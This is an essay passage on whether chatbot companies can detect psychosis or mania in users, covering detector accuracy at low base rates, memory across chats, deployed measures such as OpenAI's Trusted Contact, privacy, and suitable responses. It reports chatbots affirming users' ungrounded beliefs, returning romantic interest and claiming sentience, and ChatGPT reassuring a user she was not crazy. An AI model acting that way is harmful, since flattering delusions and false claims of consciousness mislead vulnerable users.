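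The Facebook and Google studies are closer to what a chatbot company could do. *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders* reports scores of 0.76 to 0.97 for social media studies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lowest score came from the only study of patients with a clinical diagnosis, apparently the Facebook one. Scores may therefore look better when researchers rely on people who say online that they have schizophrenia.

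The Google results are also evidence against the idea that heavier use means more danger. In the month before admission, patients made 193 searches on average, while healthy volunteers made 333. The patients' searches between midnight and 2 a.m. were shorter too. A person in early psychosis may search less and talk to a chatbot more, but a detector based on total screen time could miss someone who is withdrawing from everything.

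### How many flagged users would be ill?

When a condition is rare, most of the people flagged by even a good detector can be well. Suppose that a million people use a chatbot in a given week and that 0.07 per cent of them, OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania, really are psychotic or manic. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these 700 people finds 630. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,300 users, it flags 9,993 people who are well. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the condition, is 630 ÷ 10,623, or about 6 per cent. Even that is likely too high, because OpenAI's 0.07 per cent probably includes some people who are well.

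People in a first episode with no psychiatric history are much rarer. At 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, a million users would have 250 a year. If 58 per cent of those people had no earlier contact with specialist services, as in the Italian sample, 145 would fit this description. If each went untreated for eight months, the average for such patients in that sample, about 97 would be psychotic in any given week.

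| Whom the detector should find | Number per million users in a week | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone psychotic or manic, at OpenAI's rate | 700 | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| People in an untreated first episode, with no history | 97 | 87 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| People whose first episode starts that week, with no history | 3 | 2 or 3 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

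For the last group, the detector would flag about 4,000 people for every one it was meant to find. Most of the episodes it was meant to find would have happened without a chatbot, so an even smaller share of flags would identify a chatbot-induced case.

Existing classifiers are far less accurate than the one in this example. The Google classifier caught 48 per cent of patients and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of healthy people. At OpenAI's rate, about 1 flag in 400 would be correct. *AI Psychosis* describes a score for delusion-related language, trained on Reddit posts. In a test where about half the posts came from forums on topics such as paranoia and hallucinations, 94 per cent of the flagged posts came from those forums. If 0.07 per cent of posts came from them, about 1 flag in 100 would be correct at the same error rates. The score may also partly measure topic, since the ordinary posts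 came from forums on subjects such as cooking and physics.

The mistakes also add up over time. If the 1 per cent error rate applied at random each week, the model would wrongly flag about 41 per cent of healthy users at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as horror writers and nurses on night shifts, so fewer users would be affected but each of them would be flagged more often.

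A company could make the detector stricter. At OpenAI's rate, a detector that catches 90 per cent of ill users could wrongly flag no more than about 6 in every 10,000 healthy users if at least half its flags are to be right. A stricter detector usually misses more real cases, and it would probably miss the mild early ones first.

### Combinations, change and memory

Combining signs can raise the share of correct flags without requiring each sign to be as accurate. Suppose the chatbot asks all 10,623 flagged users how they have been sleeping. If 60 per cent of the ill users and 5 per cent of the others report several nights of very little sleep, 378 ill users and 500 healthy ones remain flagged. The share of true cases rises from 6 per cent to 43 per cent, but the second step misses 252 ill users whom the first had flagged.

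These percentages are invented, and the gain depends on the second sign adding new information. If the detector flagged people partly for writing at 4 a.m., many of the healthy people it flagged would also be short of sleep, so asking about sleep would separate the groups less well.

Heavy use is a less useful sign. In the survey of young Americans, 22 per cent of the elevated-risk group used AI several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the low-risk group. If ill and healthy users differed by the same amount here, restricting the flags to people who used the chatbot that often would raise the share of flagged people who are ill from 6 per cent to only about 12 per cent.

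Change over time might be a more useful sign, because it compares a person with their own past. Messages about cosmic signs are normal for an astrologer who has written about them for ten years, but 400 of them in a week would be abnormal for an accountant who had previously written only about spreadsheets. Psychiatrists make the same comparison when they ask a patient's family what the patient was like before.

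There is little direct evidence that a change in a sign is more informative than its level. In the Facebook study, patients' swearing and punctuation differed more from healthy people's as admission approached. Yet the classifier did no better in the last three months than a year earlier, so it may mostly have detected lasting differences between people. In *AI Psychosis*, the delusion score rose over 34 turns for simulated users based on people who often posted in the mental health forums, and fell slightly for the others. But the first group also scored twice as high on average (0.75 compared with 0.37), so the test doesn't show that tracking the trend would add much to knowing the average score.

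The case for letting a model remember past conversations is stronger. The 19 users in the chat logs had 4,761 conversations, about 250 each on average, and half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages. A model that starts each conversation afresh would typically have access to only 14 messages from a user's history of about 20,000.

Some warning signs appear only across several conversations, so a model without memory would miss them. Suppose a woman asks on Monday how long a person can safely go without sleep, on Thursday why she keeps seeing the number 11, and the following week for help with a resignation letter. Each request is ordinary, but a friend who had heard all three would ask whether she was all right. A model without memory would also miss that she used to write twice a week and now writes all night, or that she has dropped every other subject. If she splits her questions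 between two companies' chatbots, even a model with memory would see only part of the pattern.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) offers some evidence that information from earlier chats improves later replies. The company developed "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI reports that in its own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI designed the test conversations to be difficult, and none of the figures concerned psychosis.

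Some chatbots give worse replies when the conversation history is long. A separate model also avoids this problem, because it can read a short summary without continuing the story.

### What companies had deployed by late 2026

OpenAI has described its measures in the most detail. In August 2025 it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, according to Landymore's *Delusional Thinking*. A few weeks later it announced plans for ChatGPT to identify users who said they felt invincible after going without sleep, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). Pairing these signs is sensible because many healthy people feel invincible or are short of sleep, but tired people don't usually feel invincible.

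By October 2025 OpenAI had trained its default model not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that might relate to mental distress. It had also begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. The company estimated that, in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms, the updated model gave 65 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the company's own guidelines.

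In May 2026 OpenAI added a way for ChatGPT to alert someone outside the conversation. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can nominate another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case and aim to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. The message includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

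In December 2025, Anthropic described a narrower tool, a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm and directs users to support. When announcing research grants on wellbeing, the company also acknowledged that the need for caution may become clear only over a long conversation.

OpenAI's safety summaries and Trusted Contact, the two tools that carry information beyond a single chat, cover self-harm or violence but not psychosis. A cheerful man who believes an awakened AI has chosen him to save Europe would probably set off neither. Suicide is a reasonable place to start because the danger is more immediate and people often express it in plain words. But this focus leaves people least protected in the early, happy stage of a delusion, when a friend's doubts might still have some effect.

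*AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's changes, argues that the new behaviours probably often start after some damage is done. This seems right for any measure that waits for an obvious symptom. Trusted Contact also has to be set up before a crisis, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that someone already in one may find that hard.

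### Privacy, stigma and amateur diagnosis

A company can notice that someone has changed only if it keeps a record of how they were before. A record of a person's sleep, moods, drug use and strange beliefs amounts to a psychiatric file, though no doctor wrote it and the person may not know it exists. *AI Psychosis* warns that others could misuse such information, for example by targeting advertisements at vulnerable people. It calls for consent and for telling users what the system infers about them. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, which is reasonable. But the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations, so some contain mistakes, which could affect a person's later conversations.

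Monitoring is a particular problem for people who are becoming paranoid. A man who suspects that someone is reading his messages would be partly right. If the chatbot then told him it had noticed worrying patterns in his behaviour, he might take that as proof of a plot, or move to a service with no safeguards. Hiding the monitoring would avoid that reaction, but if he found out, he would have more reason for distrust.

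False flags could also be more common in some groups than in others. In the Facebook study, 67 per cent of the patients with schizophrenia-type illness were male and 49 per cent were Black, compared with 29 and 14 per cent of the healthy volunteers. The classifier used features such as swearing, slang and punctuation, which vary between communities. The researchers found that race and sex were not associated with language differences within either the patients or the volunteers, which is somewhat reassuring. Even so, a company would need to test a detector on a much larger and more varied population before trusting it. That population would need to include people who speak in tongues, believe in spirits or write about mystical experiences, since the software may treat a belief shared by their culture as a symptom.

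A chatbot can't diagnose psychosis because it can't talk to the family, order a drug test or see that a patient hasn't washed for a week. If it wrongly suggests psychosis, it could frighten a grieving woman who hears her late husband's voice, though many bereaved people have such experiences without being ill. Wrong reassurance can be just as harmful. ChatGPT told Ms. A that she was not crazy, which was also a diagnosis it wasn't qualified to make.

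These objections apply more strongly to labelling people, keeping files on them or contacting others than to replying carefully. They also have to be weighed against the risk of saying nothing, since many people in a first episode of psychosis go untreated for months.

### Which responses suit such weak evidence?

Some of the most useful responses don't require detecting whether a user is ill. A chatbot can decline to endorse a secret mission or to claim that it is conscious, whoever the user is. The company could also use software to catch romantic messages and claims of sentience from the chatbot. In the chat logs, once a user had expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely, by the researchers' measure, to express it in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

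Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic attachment. A ban that covers friendliness seems too broad, and it would take something away from people who enjoy such conversations without harm. The case against chatbots falsely claiming to be conscious is much stronger.

A weak sign can justify a question or a suggestion. If the man with the street-name theory writes at 3 a.m., the chatbot could say that it sees no evidence of a code, ask how he has been sleeping and suggest that he show the idea to a friend in the morning. The novelist would reply that the idea was for chapter six and carry on. If the chatbot did this for all 10,623 flagged users, nearly 10,000 healthy people would lose a few seconds, and 630 ill people would hear a doubt they might not hear from anyone else. The chatbot should not ask too often, because irritated users may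 ignore it or leave.

Olisaeloka and colleagues propose prompting heavy chatbot users to take breaks and sleep. They also advise clinicians to ask whether patients use chatbots more during periods of insomnia, intoxication or acute stress, and a chatbot could ask some of the same questions. Nobody has shown that such prompts prevent psychosis. They are worth trying because they take little effort, and sleep and contact with other people are good for almost everyone.

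When several signs persist for days, the chatbot could stop developing the theme, suggest a doctor and keep the conversation short. It should describe what the user has said, such as "you've slept three hours a night this week", rather than name an illness. OpenAI's published example shows how hard this is. A frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. In the example reply, the chatbot tells him that nothing can do that, offers breathing exercises and suggests a professional or a trusted friend. But then it says "Let's keep talking" and asks which part frightens him most. That may comfort him, but it also gives him a reason to stay with the chatbot when he needs to talk to a person.

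Alerting somebody else requires much stronger evidence. At 800 million weekly users, the detector in the example would flag about 8.5 million people a week. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 35,000 full-time trained reviewers. If they kept 90 per cent of the true cases and dismissed 95 per cent of the false ones, nearly half of the alerts would still concern someone who was neither psychotic nor manic.

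A strange belief alone should therefore not trigger an alert, but immediate danger can, such as a plan to hurt someone or voices like those that told Alice, a mother, to jump from a balcony. A person should review the case first, and the alert should go to a contact the user chose while well. It could still backfire if the delusion already includes that contact, as when a son suspected his mother of protecting a surveillance device.

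People with no psychiatric history are the least likely to have named a contact, because they have no reason to expect a psychotic episode. A company could reach more of them by inviting every adult to name one when they open an account, and by explaining that it might alert the contact to a dangerous loss of touch with reality as well as to self-harm.
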